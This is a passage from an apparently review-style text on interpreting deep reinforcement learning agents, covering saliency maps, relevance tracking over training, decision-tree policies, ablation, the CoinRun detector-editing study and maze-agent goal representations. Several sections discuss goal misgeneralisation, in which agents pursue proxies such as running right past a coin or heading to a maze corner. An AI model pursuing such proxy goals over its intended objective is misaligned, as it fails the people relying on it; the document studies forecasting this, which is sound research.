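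The best-known method of altering the frame comes from Greydanus and colleagues. It blurs a small area and measures how much the output changes. Let $I$ be the frame, $B$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a mask that equals 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I'_{ij} = (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I + M_{ij} \odot B$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $f$ stands for the network's action scores, the saliency of the pixel is

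$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(I) - f(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose that blurring a saw lowers the jump action's score from 1.0 to 0.4 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The saliency at that point is then half of $0.6^2$, or 0.18. Using the value estimate instead of the action scores gives a second map, which may look quite different. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues blur only around every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 64 by 64 pixels needs 169 extra runs of the network.

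Gradient methods need only one run forward and one backward. The gradient of an action's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular method that originated with image classifiers, takes gradients with respect to a layer of channels instead of the pixels. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $y$ the score of the chosen action and $Z$ the number of positions, it computes

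$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is large if raising channel $k$ would raise the score. The map $L$ is bright where channels with large weights are active. The map is coarse. If the channels are 8 by 8, each cell of the map covers an 8 by 8 pixel block of a CoinRun frame.

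Gradient and blur saliency maps both show how the network responds to a particular change in a single frame. The gradient measures the response to a change too small to see, and the blur method measures the response to blurring part of the image. Neither directly shows what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else, so researchers have to infer this from the map. The agent also never saw a blurred coin in training, so a strong response to one might mean that the network relies on the coin, or only that blurring disrupts the network.

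### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen treated such interpretations of saliency maps as hypotheses and tested them by changing the game image. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. If a saliency map is bright around the tunnel, an observer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If that is right, when someone moves the tunnel, the bright area should move with it and the agent should aim at the new place. If the bright area stays where it was, the map was marking a location and does not support the observer's conclusion.

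As their title indicates, Atrey and colleagues regard the maps as a way to find hypotheses, not as evidence for them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Selder, Fleig and colleagues, 2025) cites Atrey and colleagues' finding that researchers had verified only 7% of their claims about agents by experiment.

A map can also accurately describe the wrong output. The maps for the CoinRun agent that ran through the permeable wall, for example, described its value estimate.

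### Measuring saliency throughout training

Selder and colleagues tried to make reading saliency maps less subjective. They measured how much relevance each object received in the same 50 frames at many points during training, rather than looking at a few frames from a finished agent.

Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from an output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a total with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The method repeats this down to the pixels, and the total stays the same at each layer. The researchers first propagate relevance to the last hidden layer and keep a set $S$ of units that together hold at least 90% of it. For each of these units they make a map of the input. They then add up the relevance of the pixels belonging to each object $o$:

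$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ for the output on frame $x$, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ for that unit. Selder and colleagues call $h(o)$ the agent's attention to the object, where "attention" means only a share of relevance.

In one study, ten Breakout agents were trained with each of four algorithms. Early in training, before scores had risen noticeably, attention in all four groups moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. Attention to the bricks later rose again, to about 60%, in agents trained with deep Q-networks (DQN) and a variant, QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in those trained with PPO and a related algorithm, A2C.

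The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it made no difference to any group. The learning curves would not have distinguished QR-DQN from PPO and A2C, because all three finished with roughly 400 points.

This is closer to the evidence a forecaster needs than most work with saliency maps, because a measurement on ordinary frames distinguished agents that would fail in an altered game from agents that would not. But the four algorithms fall into only two groups, which differ in many ways besides their attention to bricks. The measurement also does not show how an agent will fail, for example by freezing or missing the ball. Its practical use is in helping a tester decide to test changes to the bricks before changes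 to the wall. Selder and colleagues list predicting robustness as future work.

A second experiment used three versions of Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One version added a second ball that earned no points. Another rewarded the agent for returning the second ball as well as for the usual points from the first. The researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Anyone who knew the reward function would have guessed the same for the version where the second ball earned nothing. The version where both balls earned points is more informative because the reward function alone is not enough to predict which ball an agent will prefer.

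The third experiment is harder to interpret. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The network relied more on data about the arm's position than on visual input, and the researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents on buttons that shifted by 10 cm, and these agents gave more weight to the buttons. But the new agents barely learned the task, with an average score of -4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would have checked the suspicion more directly.

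The main results held when Selder and colleagues repeated the analysis with other types of saliency map. With every type, somebody has to list the objects beforehand, and a list of objects will not reveal that an agent responds to the distance between the ball and the paddle, or to the ball's speed.

Measurements taken over the course of training are no more reliable than a single saliency map if no behavioural test checks them. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared saliency maps of five CoinRun agents at five points in training and concluded that rewards for curiosity broaden an agent's attention. Each agent trained on only ten levels, and Pandev did not alter the game to check the maps. The study's measure of "internal representations" comes from a separate network trained on the frames each agent collected, so it describes what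 the agent encountered, not what the agent's own network computes.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Readable policies don't require anyone to interpret a picture. The most common form in Saulières's survey is the decision tree, a branching list of conditions that ends in an action. A tree for balancing a pole on a cart might first test whether the pole leans to the right and, if it does, test how fast the pole is falling, then output a push. A person can find out what such an agent will do in any state by following the conditions.

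One way to get a tree is to copy an existing network. The simplest method is to record the network's states and actions as it plays, then fit a tree to them. This often goes wrong because small errors accumulate. A tree that copies 99% of the network's actions makes about five mistakes in an episode of 500 steps. Any of these mistakes may lead to a state that the network never visited, so the tree has no example to follow.

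VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by letting the tree play. It works as follows:

1. The network plays, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays. For every state it reaches, the program asks the network what it would have done and adds the answer to the examples.
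4. The program fits a new tree to the enlarged set and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the tree that plays best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the estimate for the best action, the weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

On open ground, the best and worst actions might be worth 9.5 and 9.4, which gives a weight of 0.1. At the edge of a chasm, they might be worth 9.5 and 0, which gives a weight of 9.5. The tree learner then trains on the state at the edge 95 times as often. This keeps the tree small because the learner does not add conditions for states where any action will do.

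### Where the copy and the network part ways

A decision tree made in this way can match the network in every training level and still be wrong about how the network chooses its actions. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always beside the end wall, so the distance to the coin and the distance to the wall sort the examples equally well. The tree-fitting program's choice between them doesn't depend on which one the network uses. If the network responds to the wall but the tree uses the distance to the coin, a reader will predict that the agent stops for a coin in the middle of the level, when it will actually run past.

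Letting the tree play does not help, because it plays the same levels. The program would have to query the network on levels where the coin and the wall are apart, but anyone who thinks to make such levels can watch the network play them instead.

The tree and the network can also disagree outside the range of the examples. A tree's last condition covers everything beyond its threshold, so if the fastest fall in the examples was 2 units per second, the tree gives the same action at 3 as at 2. The network's action scores continue to change, so it may choose a different action. A readable tree also needs readable inputs, so some methods first extract the objects on the screen and their positions. If the network also reacts to the background, a tree built from object positions cannot represent this.

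The tree's agreement with the network on familiar states is therefore weak evidence of what the network will do in an unseen one. It does support using the tree in place of the network. VIPER was designed for this, because a tree is much easier to verify. If the tree chooses the actions, its conditions are the policy, and what the network would have done no longer matters.

### Training the tree itself

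In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) presents SYMPOL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree from the start instead of a network. This is difficult because algorithms such as PPO improve a policy by following gradients, and a tree's conditions have no useful gradient. Each condition is either true or false, so shifting its threshold very slightly usually changes nothing. The gradient is then zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

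SYMPOL avoids this problem with a straight-through operator. When the tree acts, each condition gives a definite yes or no, but when the algorithm calculates the update, it treats the condition as a smooth curve. Suppose the condition is "the distance to the lava exceeds 2.5" and the distance is 3. The tree's output is yes, which counts as 1. A smooth version using the logistic function would give 0.62, with a slope of 0.24, and the update uses that slope. This lets the algorithm adjust all the thresholds and the choice of features together, whereas conventional methods set one condition at a time.

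When a decision tree is itself the agent's policy, a person reads the same model that chooses the actions, so their predictions cannot fail because of a mismatch between the tree and another model.

Marton applies this to goal misgeneralisation in a case study on DistShift, a small grid world. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach a goal in the top-right corner without stepping into lava. The goal is always in the same place, so the corner can serve as a proxy for the goal, as in the cheese maze. The case study shows the agent in the original grid and in randomised versions, before and after retraining.

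A reader can see such an agent's proxy goal in the tree before anyone randomises the grid. If none of the conditions depends on where the goal is, moving the goal cannot change what the agent does, and the reader can name the squares it will walk through. This prediction from the internals covers every possible grid, which no number of tests can do. If some conditions do depend on the goal, the reader also has to check when the agent uses them, because it may do so in only a few situations.

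Marton notes, however, that tree-based models do poorly on images and text, and most agents in this literature take raw pixels as input. A reader learns very little from a condition on the red value of one pixel out of 4,096. Larger trees also become hard to follow, even if every condition is clear. And a tree trained in this way doesn't explain an existing network, so someone who wants to know what that network will do still has to look inside it.

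### Switching off parts of a control network

*How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) was an early attempt to interpret deep reinforcement learning agents. It borrowed its approach from neuroscience, where researchers learn about brain regions by studying what happens when those regions are damaged, and applied it to agents that solve three control tasks. In the first, the agent moves a cart to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In the second, the agent swings up a pendulum without a cart. In the third, the pole starts upright on the cart and the agent only has to balance it.

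Each policy network had a layer of 400 units followed by a layer of 300. The researchers disabled a block of neighbouring units by holding their activations at zero, a procedure called ablation, and let the agent play an episode. They then shifted the block by ten units and repeated the test. Block sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer.

On average, ablating larger blocks of units reduced the return more. In the first layer, ablating up to half of the units generally did not affect the return on the balancing task, but gradually reduced it on both swing-up tasks. In the second layer, ablating even small blocks sharply reduced the return on both tasks with a cart. Ablating up to a third of that layer reduced it only slightly on the pendulum task, which has no cart. Some ablations improved the return.

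Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart. Their results fit this interpretation, but they compared networks trained separately for each task, and two networks can distribute the same skill differently because they started from different random weights. The researchers acknowledge that results from a single type of agent on three tasks are weak evidence about other networks.

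They also looked for a pattern in the activations that would distinguish harmful ablations from harmless ones, by correlating each unit's activation with the agent's chosen action during an episode. In the task with a cart and a hanging pole, disabling units 100 to 119 of the first layer strengthened these correlations and made the agent fail, which suggested that a robust network spreads its computation over many units. But disabling units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, and in that case the correlations were weak. In the pendulum task, returns were generally higher when the correlations were strong, so a rule drawn from one task could not have predicted the result in another.

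Meyes and colleagues recorded the activations at all 1,000 steps of an episode and projected them onto a flat map that places similar activations close together. The healthy agent's activations followed one path while it swung the pole up, then jumped to another as it steadied the pole. While it balanced the pole, they alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. In an agent that dropped the pole, the activations left the healthy path soon after the swing-up.

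The paper suggests that the same state might produce different activations depending on when it occurs. This is impossible in a network without memory, so the states must have differed in something a viewer hardly notices, such as which way the pole was starting to fall.

Ablation counts as an intervention under the grades of evidence set out at the start, but it shows only that the agent needs certain units, not what they compute. Setting many units to zero also gives the next layer inputs that it never received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information. All the episodes took place in tasks that the agents had trained on, so the experiments connect activations to behaviour in those tasks but do not test new situations.

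### Why so few people look inside these agents

Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda published a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. In the instalment on reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI*, he named two main papers that tried to reverse-engineer reinforcement learning systems, one about a CoinRun agent and the other about the chess program AlphaZero. He added that his own field was language models and that he was surely missing relevant work, so his impression is weak evidence that little such research existed. It also predates the maze study by Mini and colleagues and most of the work on planning.

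The most obvious explanation is that researchers have concentrated on language models, and they still do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability as a whole, describes a field that began with image classifiers and recurrent networks and then turned to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. It lists the transfer of methods beyond transformers among the open problems. Tools have had the same focus. The software library that Nanda recommended worked immediately with GPT-style language models, but researchers had to adapt it before they could study other kinds of network.

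Nanda expected reinforcement learning agents to be harder to understand than other networks, but he thought the same techniques should work because the agents are also neural networks. The difficulty he foresaw lies mainly in studying how agents learn, since an agent's behaviour affects its training data. After training, a researcher can feed the agent any frame and record its activations.

Another explanation is that each team trains its own small agents, as Meyes and colleagues, Selder and colleagues, and Pandev did with different games and architectures. One team can therefore rarely check another's account of a network, and a result about balancing a pole on a cart may not interest anyone else. Nanda warned that some simple tasks may be "too toy to be interesting". But because their agents were small, Selder and colleagues could train 50 for each version of Pong and check whether a finding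 held across all of them, which is impractical with large language models.

The shortage of shared networks has also eased. Several studies have examined the maze-solving networks of Langosco and colleagues, and anyone can download KataGo. Shared tests are still rare. Saulières mentions a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that compares methods for scoring the importance of input features, using measures such as faithfulness to the model, stability and computing time. A benchmark for predicting behaviour in unseen situations would have to supply trained agents, keep some unusual levels back, and score the forecasts that researchers made from the networks alone.

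The poor results of feature visualisation may also have discouraged researchers. This popular method searches for the image that most activates a given unit. It produces recognisable patterns in networks trained on photographs but works poorly in the CoinRun agent. This problem matters much less now, since probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders all use activations from ordinary frames rather than artificial images.

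One problem on Nanda's list, which he rated among the harder ones, is to extend the techniques used on the CoinRun agent to predict its goal misgeneralisation. This comes close to what a forecaster wants, but Langosco and colleagues had already published how their agents behave when the coin is moved. Success on those agents would therefore only show that the internals are consistent with a known result. A forecast would need a new agent that nobody had yet observed with the coin moved.

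## Object detectors in an agent that plays CoinRun

The techniques that Nanda hoped to extend come from a 2020 study in which five researchers examined a single CoinRun agent. Their agent learned by PPO over about 2 billion steps, on the original version of the game, which shows the character's speed in two squares. Each level was newly generated, and by the end of training the agent failed about 1 level in 200. The researchers wanted to know which objects the network detects, how each one affects its outputs, and whether editing the weights could remove a single skill.

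To make the network easy to study, the researchers started from the IMPALA network, cut its 12 layers of filters to five, and removed the connections that let information bypass a layer. Reducing the number of layers made the most difference, because the object detectors then ended up in one layer, the third, rather than in several. A network designed only to play well would probably be harder to interpret.

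### Finding the detectors

The third layer has 32 channels on a grid of 32 by 32 positions, and each activation depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels. The team recorded the layer's activations on a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table $X$, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. For 2,000 frames, that makes about 2 million rows. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller ones:

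$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a direction, a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Suppose that channels 9 and 12 both respond to coins, always in a ratio of 2 to 1. One row of $H$ can then hold a 2 for channel 9, a 1 for channel 12 and zeros for the other thirty, so that one number in $W$ replaces two in $X$. No entry can be negative, so directions can add up but not cancel out, which tends to separate different objects. In this network, most directions were close to a single channel.

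The team labelled each direction by finding the frames and positions where it was strongest and looking at those patches of the screen. The 16 directions included some for coins, buzzsaws, walls, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and moving characters. Some labels were ambiguous or uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and one that ends in a question mark. The team also looked for the strongest examples at each place on the screen separately, and found that the coin direction also responds to the white square that appears in the top left when the character is running right at full speed.

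Labels like these summarise frames from ordinary play, so they don't show what else might activate a direction. Feature visualisation could in principle find out, because it is not limited to recorded frames. It starts with an image $x$ of random noise and repeatedly changes it a little to raise an activation $a(x)$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, this produced only featureless clouds of colour. The team tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours, aiming for the activations of a real frame, and retraining the network on randomly generated sprites and on noisy images, but none of these helped.

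They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill. The network can recognise an object from a small arrangement of pixels, which works on the game's own frames but gives unpredictable results on other images. If so, a detector that finds coins reliably in familiar frames may respond to something else in unfamiliar ones.

### How a detector affects the value estimate

A direction that responds to coins may have no effect on the network's outputs. To measure the effect, the team used an attribution method called integrated gradients. Write the value estimate as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ stands for the third layer's activations and $F$ for everything the network computes after them. The attribution is

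$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the activations. Suppose the value estimate rises by 3 points as a coin channel goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the channel is at 2, the gradient is zero, so a method that used only the gradient at that point would attribute nothing to the channel. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 1.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 3 points. The attributions in a frame add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation in the layer set to zero.

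The team then separated the attributions into positive and negative parts and applied the factorisation to these instead of the activations. This favours directions that matter to the value estimate. Using only four directions, they found one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the character or enemies moving right. In one frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution.

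Most of the signs made sense. Coins raised the estimated chance of finishing, and enemies lowered it. But the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one next to it in the same frame. The team's best guess was that training doesn't determine the signs when objects occur together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the end of a level should raise the value by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

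These two networks would give the same estimates throughout training. If a coin appeared without a wall, one network would add 1 point to its estimate and the other would add 3. Attribution could reveal this difference in advance from ordinary frames, but only if the contributions still add up when the coin and the wall are apart.

### Explaining failures and false detections

The team used the attributions to work out, step by step, why the agent had failed particular levels. Often it failed because it lacked memory. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The character drifted too far to the right, and the saw reappeared too late for the character to avoid it. In another, the platform the character was going to land on moved below the bottom of the screen, and the character fell short. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which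 made the character step off a box onto an enemy. Unlucky sampling of actions often contributed too.

The researchers picked these examples by hand and explained them afterwards, so the examples are weak evidence of how well the method would forecast failures. Some of the forecasts that the examples suggest don't require looking at activations. For example, anyone who knows that the network has no memory can predict that it will not avoid a hazard hidden from view.

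The team looked for errors in the value estimate by searching for steps with an unusually high or low advantage. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The team called these errors hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

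In the frame with the false buzzsaw, the attributions also became hard to interpret. Most directions had large positive and negative contributions at once, and a significant part of the attribution belonged to none of them. The team saw the same problem in other frames where an unusual event pushed the outputs to extremes. Attribution was therefore least reliable in unusual frames, which a forecaster would especially need to interpret.

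### Blinding the agent to one hazard

The strongest evidence in the study comes from editing the weights. To blind the agent to an object with direction $v$, the team multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Because most directions were close to a single channel, the edit is nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. The team made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

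| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures rose mainly where the labels implied they would. The team had found the directions by their effect on the value estimate, which the agent does not use to choose actions. The extra collisions after the edits show that the policy also relies on these directions, which the attributions did not establish.

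The edit for enemies moving left also raised the number of failures caused by enemies moving right, from 12 to 97 per 10,000 levels. The team points out that enemies can change direction, so an enemy could approach unnoticed while moving left, then turn round before the collision. The edit might also impair detection of enemies moving right, and the failure rates alone don't distinguish these explanations.

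Nobody could have made this prediction just by watching the agent, because watching does not show which weights to change. But the team predicted only which failures would become more common, not how common they would become. They also predicted how a damaged network would behave on ordinary levels, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know what an undamaged network will do on unusual ones.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making the saws invisible raised failures from them by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, or 39% as much. By repeating the procedure, the team could reach about 50%, but no more without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", but the team did not test whether removing it as well would raise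 failures as much as making the saws invisible.

These undiscovered detectors make it hard to predict that the agent will ignore an object. A researcher would have to find every detector to be sure, and the buzzsaw result shows how easily some can be missed. By contrast, finding one working detector is enough to show that the agent can respond to an object.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, describes a later experiment on a CoinRun agent with memory. Whenever the network's hidden state moved in the direction for buzzsaws, the researchers moved it in the direction for boxes instead. Boxes are safe to land on, so the agent should start jumping onto buzzsaws, and according to the draft it did this much more often. Predicting this particular mistake is more specific than predicting a rise in failures. However, the draft has placeholders instead of statistics, so the size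 of the effect is unknown.

### Do varied levels make a network easier to interpret?

The third layer was much easier to interpret than the others. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised arrangements of colours, and the later layers mixed several objects in ways that were hard to disentangle. The team noticed that the game's variety is also concentrated at a middle level. The generator makes endless new arrangements of objects, but the objects come from a short list and the rules of the game never change. According to *Network Randomization* (2019), CoinRun has 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

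This led the team to form the diversity hypothesis, which says that varied training data usually lead to interpretable features and that such features rarely appear without variety. The variety has to be of the same kind as the features. For example, new arrangements of objects should produce interpretable detectors for objects but not for colours. The team argued that a network trained without variety can memorise its few levels, so training does not favour features that apply more widely. They expected that variety would sometimes fail to produce interpretable features, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

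To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each network. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The last column below gives the average score across the four combinations of network and researcher, with the range in brackets.

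| Training levels | Training levels completed (two networks) | New levels completed (two networks) | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96%, 99.97% | 61.81%, 64.13% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 99.82%, 99.86% | 66.95%, 67.64% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 99.67%, 99.70% | 74.93%, 73.46% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.65%, 99.46% | 89.87%, 90.36% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.47%, 99.39% | 97.53%, 97.44% | 68% (54–90%) |
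| 30,000 | 99.55%, 99.50% | 98.66%, 98.89% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.57%, 99.37% | 99.25%, 99.35% | 84% (70–96%) |

Networks became much more interpretable as the number of training levels rose from 1,000 to 30,000, while their training scores hardly changed. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate climbed smoothly through the level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this estimate responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

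The researchers called their judgements subjective and noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one of them judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but could partly guess from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which introduced some selection bias. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

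Another problem is that the scoring rule marked a feature down if the value estimate depended on something irrelevant, such as a background object. Networks that depend on backgrounds also tend to fail on new levels, so the last two columns should rise together to some extent even if the hypothesis is false. If the only goal is to know how well an agent handles new levels from the same generator, testing it on a few hundred is quicker and more accurate than judging its features.

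The failure of feature visualisation is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Retraining on randomly generated sprites added visual variety, but the visualisations remained uninterpretable. The team suggested that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it. Pandev's later study of CoinRun agents does not help settle this, because all five agents trained on ten levels.

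### Robot arms trained with random colours

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) used far more visual variety. The researchers trained agents in simulation to move a robot arm to a red ball, using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. For half of the agents, they kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the ball, a technique called domain randomisation. Half of each group also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. The researchers trained five agents for each combination of these conditions on each of two robots, Fetch and Jaco.

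They concluded that randomisation made the agents' representations more "entangled". To measure this, they recorded activations in the normal scene and in altered ones, for example with dim light, visual noise or an extra object. Entanglement is high if activations from different scenes lie close together, which makes it hard to tell which scene the agent saw. In Jaco agents with joint data, the score in the last hidden layer was 0.66 without randomisation and 1.37 with it. The more entangled network responds less to irrelevant changes in the scene. This does not make it harder to interpret or count against the diversity hypothesis, because the score does not measure whether a feature mixes several objects.

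Some of their other results support the hypothesis. Feature visualisation produced simple, colourful patterns for agents trained without randomisation. For agents trained with randomisation, the first layer showed edges, and the second showed patterns resembling the red ball surrounded by blue-green. The images for the value estimate and the actions were still largely uninterpretable. A filter's image was also not always a reliable guide to its importance. Disabling one filter whose image was almost black reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

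Dai and colleagues also tested the agents with a red cube beside the ball. Fetch agents trained without randomisation had many second-layer filters for red, whether or not they received joint data. The cube distracted both types, but to very different degrees. The success rate fell from 100% to 77.5% for agents without joint data and to 24.3% for agents with it. The comparison is rough because the filter images come from the best agent of each type and the success rates from all five. Still, it suggests that filter images are more useful for choosing a test than for predicting its result.

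Pixel saliency maps did no better. Two types of Jaco agent lost more than 70 percentage points when the cube appeared, but the maps highlighted the cube strongly for one type and barely for the other.

Training on varied scenes did not guarantee good performance in simple ones. Jaco agents trained with randomisation and without joint data reached almost every target in scenes with random colours, but only 65% in the simulator's plain default colours. This surprised Dai and colleagues, because the default scene seems to be just one more combination of colours.

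### Would this analysis have predicted what happens when the coin moves?

The agents known to run past a displaced coin differ from the one the 2020 team studied. Langosco and colleagues trained them on the Procgen version of the game, for a tenth as many steps as the 2020 agent. Their results show which mistakes a forecaster could make, but because of these differences, they don't show what the 2020 agent would do.

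In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the value estimate and the policy had learned different proxies, so a forecast has to start from the policy. Knowing that the coin direction raises the value estimate is not enough to predict that the agent will go to the coin. Integrated gradients can also be applied to the score for an action such as "right", but the attributions then explain only the difference between the score on the actual frame and the score with all the layer's activations at zero. If the network favours "right" whatever it sees, that preference is already present in the score at zero activations, and the method doesn't attribute it to any object. A forecaster who looked only at which objects had high attributions would then miss this preference, which is the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour.

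A more direct test would be to edit the agent by removing the coin direction, and compare its action probabilities with and without it on ordinary frames near the end of a level. If the probabilities changed, the coin would have some influence on how the agent moves. If not, the agent might be ignoring the coin or using a second coin detector that nobody had found. The 2020 team blinded its agent only to buzzsaws and to enemies moving left, but the buzzsaw result is a reason to take the possibility of a second detector seriously.

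Even a complete account of how the network processes ordinary frames might not apply to frames with a displaced coin. In training, coins always appear near a wall, and the image patch that a third-layer activation depends on is large enough to contain parts of both. The false coin in the background was also next to a wall, so the coin direction may partly depend on the wall. Coins also never appear in the left half of the screen during training, because the character approaches from the left and the episode ends when it touches the coin. Once an agent has run past a displaced coin, the coin is in a part of the screen where none appeared during training.

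In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) identify a similar problem in methods that train an agent to ignore irrelevant parts of the image. A separate network usually computes the mask from the whole frame, and nobody knows how that network will behave on unseen frames. Their method instead divides the image into parts and determines separately for each pair whether information may pass between them. In the first layer, this depends only on the features of the two parts, so a change elsewhere in the image can affect the result only by altering those features. A penalty during training also limits how many connections the policy uses. After training on 200 levels per game, these agents did significantly better on unseen Procgen levels than agents trained with standard PPO or with a mask computed from the whole frame.

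A researcher can know some of these limits from the design, without examining the trained network, but they don't determine which goal the agent learns. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that only runs right needs less information than one that also looks for the coin, so a penalty on connections could even favour the wrong goal.

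## Goal representations in an agent that solves mazes

In the CoinRun study, the researchers edited the network and predicted which accidents would become more common. Mini and colleagues had a more specific aim, which was to control where an agent goes. They chose the maze network trained with the 5 by 5 cheese region because it behaves inconsistently when the cheese is outside that region. It sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner and occasionally to neither.

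### Predicting the choice from three distances

The researchers first looked for a pattern in the behaviour. Their logistic regression, which predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the mouse would reach the cheese, turns a weighted sum of three distances into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

The forecast is "cheese" if this probability exceeds one half. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. All three weights were negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as any of the distances grows.

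| Distances used | Runs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | 77.3% |
| Both distances from the decision square | 75.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Six distances | 84.1% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, while removing either of the other two variables lowers it by less than one point. If the mouse simply preferred short walks, the cheese's distance from the corner would not affect its choices. In one maze, the mouse made a detour of four squares for cheese near the top right, but in another it ignored cheese two squares from its starting point at the bottom left.

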